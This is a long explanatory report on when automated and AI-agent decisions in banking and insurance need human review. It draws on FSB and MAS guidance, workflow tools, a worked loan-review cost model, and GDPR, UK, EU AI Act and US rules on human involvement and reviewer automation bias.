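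The FSB published the final text on 15 October 2026. According to CNA, a Singapore news broadcaster, the FSB now describes more intensive oversight as critical for higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final version bases the intensity of oversight on the materiality and risk of the use, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The June draft already included those five factors, so the main change is the more explicit demand for triggers.

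The FSB also dropped its June suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents in a way that treats them as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase had objected in a July 2026 letter, *Response to Consultation*, and asked the FSB to concentrate on attribution and accountability instead. In the final text, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

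A manager usually raises a clerk's approval limit as the clerk builds up a good record, on the assumption that the clerk's judgement will carry over to larger cases. That assumption is weak for an agent. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's final report, which warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A trigger for human review may therefore stop suiting the agent after such a change, even if nobody has altered the trigger.

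JPMorganChase proposes that firms define boundaries at which an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or defer to a person, depending on how serious, reversible, sensitive and externally visible the action is. Firms would prohibit some actions, require approval from one or two people for others, and apply only additional controls to still others. The bank also notes that controls set before launch may not be enough, because an agent's behaviour may be determined only when it runs.

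An agent should not be the sole judge of whether a trigger for human review applies, because the misjudgement that makes a step dangerous can also make it look harmless to the agent. It is safer to put the test in separate software. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published a framework that takes this approach, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with banks and technology firms on 3 July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the framework is needed because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice.

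SAFR has four parts, according to The Business Times' *放慢脚步，加快速度*, an article produced with MAS:

- Software verifies that the agent is the one it purports to be.
- A rulebook states what the agent may do and within what limits.
- A check compares each proposed action with the rulebook before the action takes place.
- A tamper-proof log records every decision.

Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls the framework's third part "governance checkpoints", though software does the checking and a person need not be involved. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework also covers when to trigger human review and is meant for actions such as approving credit applications. Xinhua reports that firms have tested the framework in payments and treasury, wealth management, compliance reviews and client services, but gives no results.

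In the loan example, a check of this kind would compare the loan with the bank's limits and pass it, because 4,200 is within them. The check would help only if the rulebook required something more, such as a second source for the income.

The SAFR framework sets no supervisory expectations and does not anticipate any, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

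On 7 October 2026, MAS issued separate guidelines on AI risk management that cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Firms should meet sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Human control over AI systems belongs to the later phase, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. MAS wants stricter controls on AI used for credit decisions and insurance underwriting, and treats a system's autonomy as one factor in its risk. Basic policies are enough for AI that drafts emails or summarises internal meetings. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so Singapore has not yet set specific expectations about when an agent must ask a human.

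### How a platform pauses a run

On a low-code platform, a human checkpoint is a block in the workflow. In Microsoft's Power Automate, the builder adds an approval block, names the reviewers, and chooses whether one response is enough or everyone must agree. The run pauses at this block while reviewers receive a request by email, in Microsoft Teams or on an approvals page. They approve or reject it and can add a comment. The run then resumes, and a condition block chooses the next branch based on the decision.

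The builder chooses what the reviewer sees, which is a title, some details and perhaps a link or an attachment. If the analyst who built the loan workflow fills the details with only the applicant's name, the amount and the risk score, the reviewer has nothing to check the figure of 4,200 against. Mills's list of choices that firms have to make includes what reviewers should see, where approval is necessary and how to record a challenge. In practice, the analyst may make the first of these choices in a few minutes by filling in a text box.

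UiPath's product for human checkpoints is Action Center. One block in the script creates a task with a form, and another suspends the run until somebody completes it. The orchestrator saves the state of the run and frees the bot for other work. When the reviewer submits the form, the run continues, possibly on a different machine. The builder can make form fields editable, so a reviewer can correct 4,200 to 2,400 and the workflow continues with the right figure. For documents, UiPath also offers a validation screen that shows the page next to the values the software extracted from it. This screen would suit a checkpoint after step 2 well.

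A workflow should pause for human review between steps, not in the middle of one. If a bot has already logged in to the lending system when the run stops, the session will probably have expired by the time a reviewer answers. The case may also have changed, since an applicant can take out another loan over a long weekend. A careful builder therefore has the workflow fetch the credit data again after a long wait.

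An approval request may go unanswered. Microsoft limits a cloud flow to 30 days, including time spent waiting for an approval, and the builder can set a shorter limit on the approval block. If the time runs out and the builder has not added a branch for that case, the blocks that follow do not run, the run ends as a failure, and the applicant hears nothing. In UiPath, the builder can place a timer beside the wait, and whichever finishes first determines what happens next.

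A bank is setting lending policy when it chooses what happens on a timeout. If the run approves the loan, applications skip the bank's strictest checkpoint whenever the reviewers are too busy. If it declines, the bank turns applicants away because it is short of staff. Passing the task to a second reviewer or a manager is usually best, but it only works if that person has time.

Power Automate lets a reviewer reassign a request to a colleague unless the builder has switched this off, and UiPath lets people with the right permission move tasks between reviewers. Reassignment keeps work going during holidays, but it can also send a loan to someone who has no authority to approve it, or to the person who submitted it. The builder can have the workflow check who responded before it continues.

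An AI agent can also change a transaction after a person has approved it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who are moving approval outside the AI and binding it to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that the approval no longer applies if any of these changes. Scripted workflows would benefit from the same rule, since a builder can easily write one that asks for approval of a figure and then rereads it from a spreadsheet that someone has since edited.

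### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to decide which cases to stop. Let p be the chance that the workflow's decision is wrong, L the loss if nobody corrects it, d the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and c the cost of one review. A review prevents a loss of p × L × d on average, so the bank should review a case when

p × L × d > c.

Suppose a wrong decision on a small loan costs £400 on average, a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions they see, and a review costs £3 (four minutes at £45 an hour). The cut-off for p, the chance of error, is 3 ÷ (400 × 0.6), or 1.25%. The bank should review any application above that and process the rest without review.

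The usual review triggers are rough versions of this rule. A value limit holds p and d fixed and depends only on L. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a review pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or £250. Irreversibility matters because L should include only the loss that a reviewer can still prevent. If the bank could recover half of the £400 after paying it out, a review at that stage would be worth half as much as one before payment, and the cut-off error rate would double to 2.5%. For a step outside the approved scope, there are no past cases from which to estimate p, so the rule can't be applied, which is a good reason to stop the run automatically.

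The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overturn sound decisions. If a reviewer overturns one sound decision in a hundred, and each such mistake costs £100, these mistakes add an expected £1 to the £3 cost of reviewing a sound case, and the cut-off rises to about 1.7%.

It also treats d as known, but the 0.6 is an assumption, and reviewers' actual performance varies a great deal with the task and the screen they use. If d were 0.2, the cut-off would be 3.75%. For some decisions, the law requires a person regardless of the calculation.

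### Calibrating the confidence score

To use the rule, the bank needs p for each application. It can get p from the model's confidence score only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the readings that score 0.95 are right. A model can rank its readings sensibly, with the doubtful ones at the bottom, and still give scores that are far from the true probabilities. If 3% of the readings that score 0.99 are wrong, a bank that relies on the score will assume a 1% chance of error and skip reviews that it should carry out.

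To calibrate the score, the bank takes payslips that people have already read, groups the model's readings of them by score, and counts the errors in each group. It then uses each group's observed error rate in place of the score. Each group needs a lot of payslips. In a group of 1,000 with a true error rate of 1.25%, the bank would find about a dozen errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2%. With 200 payslips it would expect two or three errors, too few for a precise estimate.

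A wrong reading does not always lead to a wrong decision. If the model reads an income of 2,400 as 2,410, the loan decision will almost certainly be the same. The p in the rule is the chance that the decision is wrong, so the bank should ideally rerun steps 3 and 4 with the correct incomes and count how many results change.

Suppose the payslip reader was well calibrated and half of its misreadings would change the loan decision. Based on its score of 0.95, the misread payslip had a 2.5% chance of leading to a wrong decision. That is twice the cut-off, so the rule would have sent the application to a reviewer. A builder who had picked a threshold of 0.9 because it is a round number would have let it through.

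Calibration also goes out of date. If the vendor updates the payslip reader, or applicants start sending screenshots from a new payroll app, the bank has to measure it again.

### Ten thousand applications

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month and the workflow gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. The bank adds a calibrated confidence trigger to the existing referral, and together they send 15% of applications to a reviewer. These 1,500 cases contain 70% of the errors, or 140. Reviewers correct 60% of those, or 84, and miss the other 56. Another 60 errors never reach a reviewer, so 116 pass in total. At four minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours a month.

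The next table compares this with the alternatives, using the same £400, £3 and 60%.

| Policy | Hours of review | Errors corrected | Errors that pass | Loss avoided minus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 | £0 |
| Random 15% | 100 | 18 | 182 | £2,700 |
| 15% chosen by triggers | 100 | 84 | 116 | £29,100 |
| Every application | 667 | 120 | 80 | £18,000 |

Reviewing every application is better than reviewing none, because the average error rate is 2% and review saves more than it costs when the rate is above 1.25%. But the triggers flag most of the applications with errors. The remaining 8,500 have an error rate of about 0.7%, so reviewing them costs more than it saves.

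The comparison probably overstates the value of reviewing every application, since it assumes that reviewers stay as sharp over 667 hours as over 100. Mills warns that oversight can weaken when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. If d fell below 0.375, reviewing every application would lose money.

A bank can correct more errors without adding reviews. Raising d from 0.6 to 0.8, perhaps by putting the payslip next to the extracted figure, would correct 112 errors. Improving the triggers so that the same 1,500 reviewed cases included 90% of the errors would correct 108.

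The bank still needs the random sample to check whether the 8,500 unreviewed applications really have an error rate of 0.7%. At that rate, a sample of 200 a month would contain one or two errors, too few to estimate the rate reliably. Over a year it would contain about 17, and reviewers as good as the ones above would notice about 10 of them. The bank would therefore want its sample reviewers to work more slowly and carefully than the others.

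The cut-off depends on whose losses L includes. The £400 counts only the bank's loss. A borrower who cannot repay may lose far more, and an applicant whom the bank wrongly declines also loses something, while the bank loses only its profit on a small loan. If the bank counts another £600 of harm to the customer, L becomes £1,000 and the cut-off falls to 0.5%. The 8,500 remaining applications are then above the cut-off on average, so reviewing every application becomes the better policy.

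### The objection to broad approval

Financial firms mostly accept human review of risky cases but object to a general requirement for human approval. In its reply to the FSB's June draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a group of trade bodies for banks and other capital-market firms, asked the FSB to avoid language that could require human oversight in all circumstances. For low-risk and internal uses, it considers automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing easier to sustain than manual steps that are "not value-adding". JPMorganChase calls human approval an important safeguard for agents' irreversible or high-impact actions, but thinks human review has practical limits where several agents work together. It lists sampling and review after the event among the alternatives.

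In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, concludes that requiring human approval too broadly can undo the savings expected from automation. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while the language model's usage fees made up 20 to 25%.

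However, a review's share of running costs is a poor guide to whether it is worthwhile. The share is high partly because the model is cheap to run. It is more useful to compare the cost of review with the losses avoided, which the McKinsey figure leaves out. In the loan example, the reviews cost £4,500 a month, quite possibly more than everything else in the workflow, and they prevent £33,600 of losses.

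Firms can also make each review cheaper instead of reviewing less. The Business Times' Chinese-language article describes how the payments company Stripe split its compliance reviews into small tasks, had agents collect and prepare the information, and left the final decision to human reviewers. Handling time fell by 26%, though this figure warrants some caution because it comes from Amazon Web Services, which supplies the platform. If the loan bank's cost per review fell by as much, from £3 to £2.22, the cut-off would drop from 1.25% to about 0.9%, and the bank could justify reviewing more applications. But a reviewer who relies on an agent's summary may correct fewer errors, which would lower d as well.

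There is little dispute about clearly low-risk uses. The FSB's final text ties oversight to risk, and MAS asks only for basic policies where poor performance would do no material harm. Cases like the small loan are harder, because each decision might pass for low-risk on its own but there are thousands of them. Pan lists a suspected fraud, a rejected loan and a large transfer to a new counterparty as cases that may warrant a person's judgement. His list does not include an approved small loan, which is the kind of decision that went wrong in the example.

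Pan accepts that a bank may need a human checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. He also wants evidence of where reviewers catch material problems and where they only add delay.

The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modification, and those who override them so often that the agent may be at fault. In the loan example, reviewers should change about 84 of the 1,500 cases they see, or 5.6%. If the figure dropped to 1%, the bank could not tell from the rate alone whether the payslip reader had improved, the triggers were sending the wrong cases, or the reviewers had stopped looking at the payslips. To find out, it would need a second person to review some of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

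## Decisions that the law reserves for a person

The most profitable review policy for the loan bank left 8,500 of its 10,000 monthly applications to the software, but the law does not always leave that choice to the firm. European data protection law restricts significant decisions about people made without human involvement, and American law reserves certain refusals by health insurers for a clinician. Most of these rules also specify what the person must be able to do, so a signature alone is not enough.

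### The general bar in the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. France had already barred its courts in 1978 from basing assessments of a person's behaviour solely on automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive turned this into a general right, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

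A firm may still automate such a decision in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or trade union membership. Even a payslip can contain such data. A German one usually shows whether the employee pays church tax, so the bank should make sure that step 2 extracts only the income.

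In 2017 guidelines, the European data protection authorities wrote that human involvement has to be more than a token review. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a firm has to comply even if nobody complains.

The Dutch data protection authority has imposed the largest penalty so far for unlawful automated decision-making. It fined Uber almost €825 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated the drivers poorly, and drivers lost their Uber income while suspended. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

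### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in the court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

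The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the judges worked through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring clearly met the GDPR's definition of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, and software alone produced the score.
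3. The effect must be legal or similarly significant. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. They also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how the bureau calculated it.

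According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depends on the factual finding about what lenders do. The same score could therefore be a decision when one lender follows it and only evidence when another weighs it against other factors. The judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it.

### Steps 3 and 4 of the loan workflow

When the cut-off rule in step 4 declines an applicant, the decision is almost exactly the example in the GDPR's preamble, the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Arguing that a person chose the cut-offs would not help the bank, because the rule can't apply them until step 3 has profiled the applicant.

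The approval of the applicant with the misread payslip probably falls under Article 22 as well. The article covers both favourable and unfavourable decisions, and a loan agreement has legal effects because it obliges the borrower to repay.

The bank both produces the score and acts on it, so Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling would matter more if the bank bought its score from a credit bureau and step 4 simply followed it. The bureau would then need its own exception and would owe applicants an explanation.

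Referred applications are less clear. A loan officer decides them, so formally the decision is not solely automated. But if officers in practice apply a third cut-off by hand, approving everyone above a certain score and declining everyone below it, an applicant could argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the score decided the case. The bank could reply that the judges were closing a gap between two companies, each of which could say the other was responsible, and that no such gap exists inside one bank. That seems the better reading of the judgment, but it helps the bank only if the officers genuinely review the applications.

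For the 8,500 applications that nobody reviews, the bank needs one of the exceptions. The obvious one is the contract, but the automated decision has to be necessary for it, and the European authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. Reviewing every application would take 667 hours a month, the work of four or five people, at a cost of about £30,000. That is expensive for a small-loan business but feasible, so a regulator might doubt that automation is necessary. The bank could answer that customers apply online because they want a result within minutes. Consent is a possible alternative, but it has to be freely given, so the bank would need to offer a human decision to applicants who refuse the automated one.

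The European Commission proposed in November 2025 letting firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision, which would settle most of this argument in the bank's favour. The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed theirs (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

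Lenders must also consider the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The processing does not have to be "solely" automated, so an applicant also has this right if a loan officer used an automated score in deciding to decline them.

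### The right to an explanation

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The CJEU dealt with this in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it disclosed even suggested that her credit was good.

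In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the customer, CK, was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and a year's worth of other scores for comparison. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the CJEU's standard, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might.

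A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

Suppose the payslip reader makes the opposite mistake. An applicant earns 4,200 a month, step 2 reads 2,400, and the rule declines the loan. The applicant can't find the error from a letter that blames only "our credit assessment", but will see it at once if the letter says that the bank used an income of 2,400 and would have approved the loan at 3,100.

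This creates a problem for step 6, where a language model drafts the letter. The language model may give a plausible reason for declining the loan that is not the reason that applied in this case. The bank can reduce that risk by calculating the comparison from the actual risk model and cut-offs, and using the language model only to word the result.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive.

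A British firm may now make significant decisions about people by solely automated means without meeting one of the three European exceptions, provided it has safeguards in place. Decisions that use sensitive data still need special grounds, such as explicit consent. The firm also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", which covers purposes approved in advance as being in the public interest, for any of these decisions.

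Article 22C requires the firm to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers these safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM). A loan applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The firm has one month to act on a challenge and can take two more months if the case is complex.

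Article 22C also applies to approvals that are significant decisions. This could help catch the original payslip error, since some applicants would correct the bank if the approval letter stated an income of 4,200.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

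- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have suitable training and understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects a person to review every decision, and expects a record of how that person took part. Spot checks do not count, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. The review must also happen before the firm applies the decision to the person it affects.

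Several checkpoints that make sense on cost would therefore not change the legal position of the decisions they cover. A British version of the loan bank could send 1,500 applications a month to reviewers and treat those as decisions with human involvement, but it would still owe the safeguards to the other 8,500 applicants, and its random sample would not change that. Checking the approvals the next morning would probably be too late to count as human involvement, because applicants would already have their results.

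The ICO does not regard every automatic outcome as a decision. When a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, the shop makes the decision and the card terminal only applies it. Steps 3 and 4 together are a decision, because step 3 evaluates personal data to judge how risky someone is, and the ICO uses that kind of evaluation to distinguish a decision from a rule. Considered alone, step 4 looks like the card terminal applying the shop's choice.

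The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was still a draft in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO had planned a final version for the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, though it still uses the abbreviation ICO.

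AI agents will probably get separate treatment. The ICO asked for evidence on them between 8 October and 20 November 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects firms to decide deliberately how much autonomy an agent has and to set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. For the loan bank, they apply to step 3 from December 2027. The rules divide duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own risk model is both provider and deployer.

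Article 14 concerns the provider's design. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider either builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
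- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A risk model that shows the loan officer only a number would probably fail this test, because the officer could overrule the model but would have no basis for doing so.

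Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Authority depends partly on management, so a loan officer whose manager questions every override has less authority than the job description implies. A loan officer who has only ninety seconds per case lacks support.

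Neither article requires a person to make each decision. A bank could satisfy both with trained staff who monitor the risk model, investigate anomalies and can stop it, while the rule in step 4 continues to approve loans. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR may require the bank to involve a person in an individual case. The bank has to comply with both sets of rules, and a design that satisfies one may well not satisfy the other.

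Under the AI Act, the bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by such a decision the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role, unless other EU law already does.

### Insurers' refusals in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and federal law does not require a person to review a declined loan. California comes closest, with rules on automated decision-making technology that apply from 1 January 2027. These rules cover lending decisions, but they will not apply to most of a bank's lending data because California's privacy law exempts data already covered by the federal financial privacy act.

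Health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and a refusal can mean that the patient goes without. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars health plans and insurers from letting an AI tool, algorithm or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

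Software can still assist, but it must not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Approvals can be fully automatic because the law restricts only decisions that reduce or postpone care. The law does not cover health plans in which employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves, because federal law largely exempts such plans from state insurance rules.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. If an insurer expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review the case before the decision goes out. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital,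 but it cannot end the care based on that prediction alone. CMS later proposed specific safeguards for AI in the programme but declined to adopt them in April 2025, leaving the requirement for clinical review in place.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed California in 2025 with laws on the use of AI or on human review in insurers' denials. Arizona's law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, goes furthest in defining the review. The insurer's medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

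The American rules are narrower than Article 22 but stricter in one respect. A Californian health insurer cannot automate a refusal even with the patient's consent, whereas a European lender can if it qualifies for an exception and offers a review afterwards.

### The tests side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Who must decide | Powers the person needs | Customer's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person, unless an exception applies | Authority and ability to change the decision | Explanation; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention, a hearing and a challenge |
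| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same, if no person was meaningfully involved | Software may decide; a person reviews on request | Discretion to alter the result, training, access to the relevant data | Information, representations, human intervention, challenge |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Nobody in particular; trained staff oversee the system | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | Notice, and often an explanation |
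| California, SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | Licensed physician or other competent health professional | Clinical judgement of the individual case | Complaint to the insurer, then independent medical review |
| Medicare Advantage | Expected refusal on grounds of medical necessity | Physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise | Knowledge of the field and of Medicare's coverage criteria | Appeal to a different physician, then independent review |

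### A reviewer who almost always agrees

None of these laws sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must disagree with the software. A loan officer who agrees with it in 99 cases out of 100 may be careless, or the software may be very good. The ICO came closest to addressing this in 2019, while developing its approach to auditing AI. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the ICO's position that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

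It seems right to judge a reviewer's agreement rate against how often a careful reviewer would change the software's decisions. At the loan bank, a careful reviewer should change about 5.6% of cases and so has about a 0.3% chance of agreeing with the software 100 times in a row. The bank should therefore investigate a reviewer who does. If the software were better and a careful reviewer would change only 0.5% of cases, that reviewer would agree 100 times in a row about 60% of the time, and the bank could learn almost nothing from those agreements.

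An overall rate can also hide careless review of one group. The ICO studied employers that use automated scores to sort job applicants, and most believed that their managers made the decisions. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager is trained to review every candidate, but looks properly at those the tool marks green and only glances at those it marks red before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Candidates in the same recruitment round can therefore have different legal positions.

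The loan bank could have the same problem. Its reviewers might change the expected 84 of 1,500 cases without reversing any proposed declines. The bank should therefore measure agreement separately for approvals and declines.

The SCHUFA ruling is harder to reconcile with this approach, because it counted the fact that lenders nearly always refused applicants with low scores, however much thought they had given each case. A lender with an excellent score and diligent staff would also refuse nearly all low scorers, so on a strict reading the bureau's score would be a decision even then. That is defensible for the bureau, since applicants need an explanation that only the bureau can give. It would be a strange way to judge the lender's own staff, because their work would count for less as the score improved.

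Agreement also has to come from the right person with the right information. Under SB 1120, a physician can make the decision by agreeing with the software, but only after reading the patient's record. Journalists reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed batches of refusals without opening the records, which would not meet that standard. Under the AI Act, it does not breach Article 14 for a loan officer to agree with the system every time if the system allows overrides, but a supervisor might then ask whether the bank has given the officer the training and time that Article 26 requires.

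In a dispute, the bank would need evidence from individual cases showing that the officer opened the payslip, how long the review took, and what reason the officer gave. For cases near a cut-off, it could ask officers to record their own view before they see the score. Agreement between the view and the score would then be some evidence of independent judgement, though each of these cases would take longer.

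## How often reviewers catch errors

The loan bank's review policy assumes that reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions they see. If the true share is much lower, the bank is paying for reviews that leave most errors uncorrected. Researchers have tested reviewers in simulated tasks and in working firms, with widely varying results.

### The European Commission's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an online experiment in summer 2023 with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

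To get applicants whose performance they knew, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and play a lending game. Each player received a loan worth about €4.30, the money tripled, and the player decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on the results. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

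Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times. Some worked alone, some saw grades from a fair model and some from a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Reviewers followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. Those who worked without a model tended to prefer women. This preference disappeared with the fair models and became a preference for men with the generic ones, which also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. A warning did not cancel out the models' influence.

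Even so, these reviewers often went against the model. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice even when it would help, rather than to automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair models partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred.

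Only a few euros were at stake in the experiment, and no real applicant lost a loan. It also measured discrimination, so it gives little idea of how often a loan officer would notice a misread income. The follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers may be more useful to a bank. The volunteers put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

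### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes older research on two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a loan officer approves a referred application because the risk score looks fine, without noticing that the income is wrong. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the officer assumes that a payslip is right because no alert appeared.

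Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed the problem to limited attention, which makes people especially likely to skip their own check when they are busy with other things.

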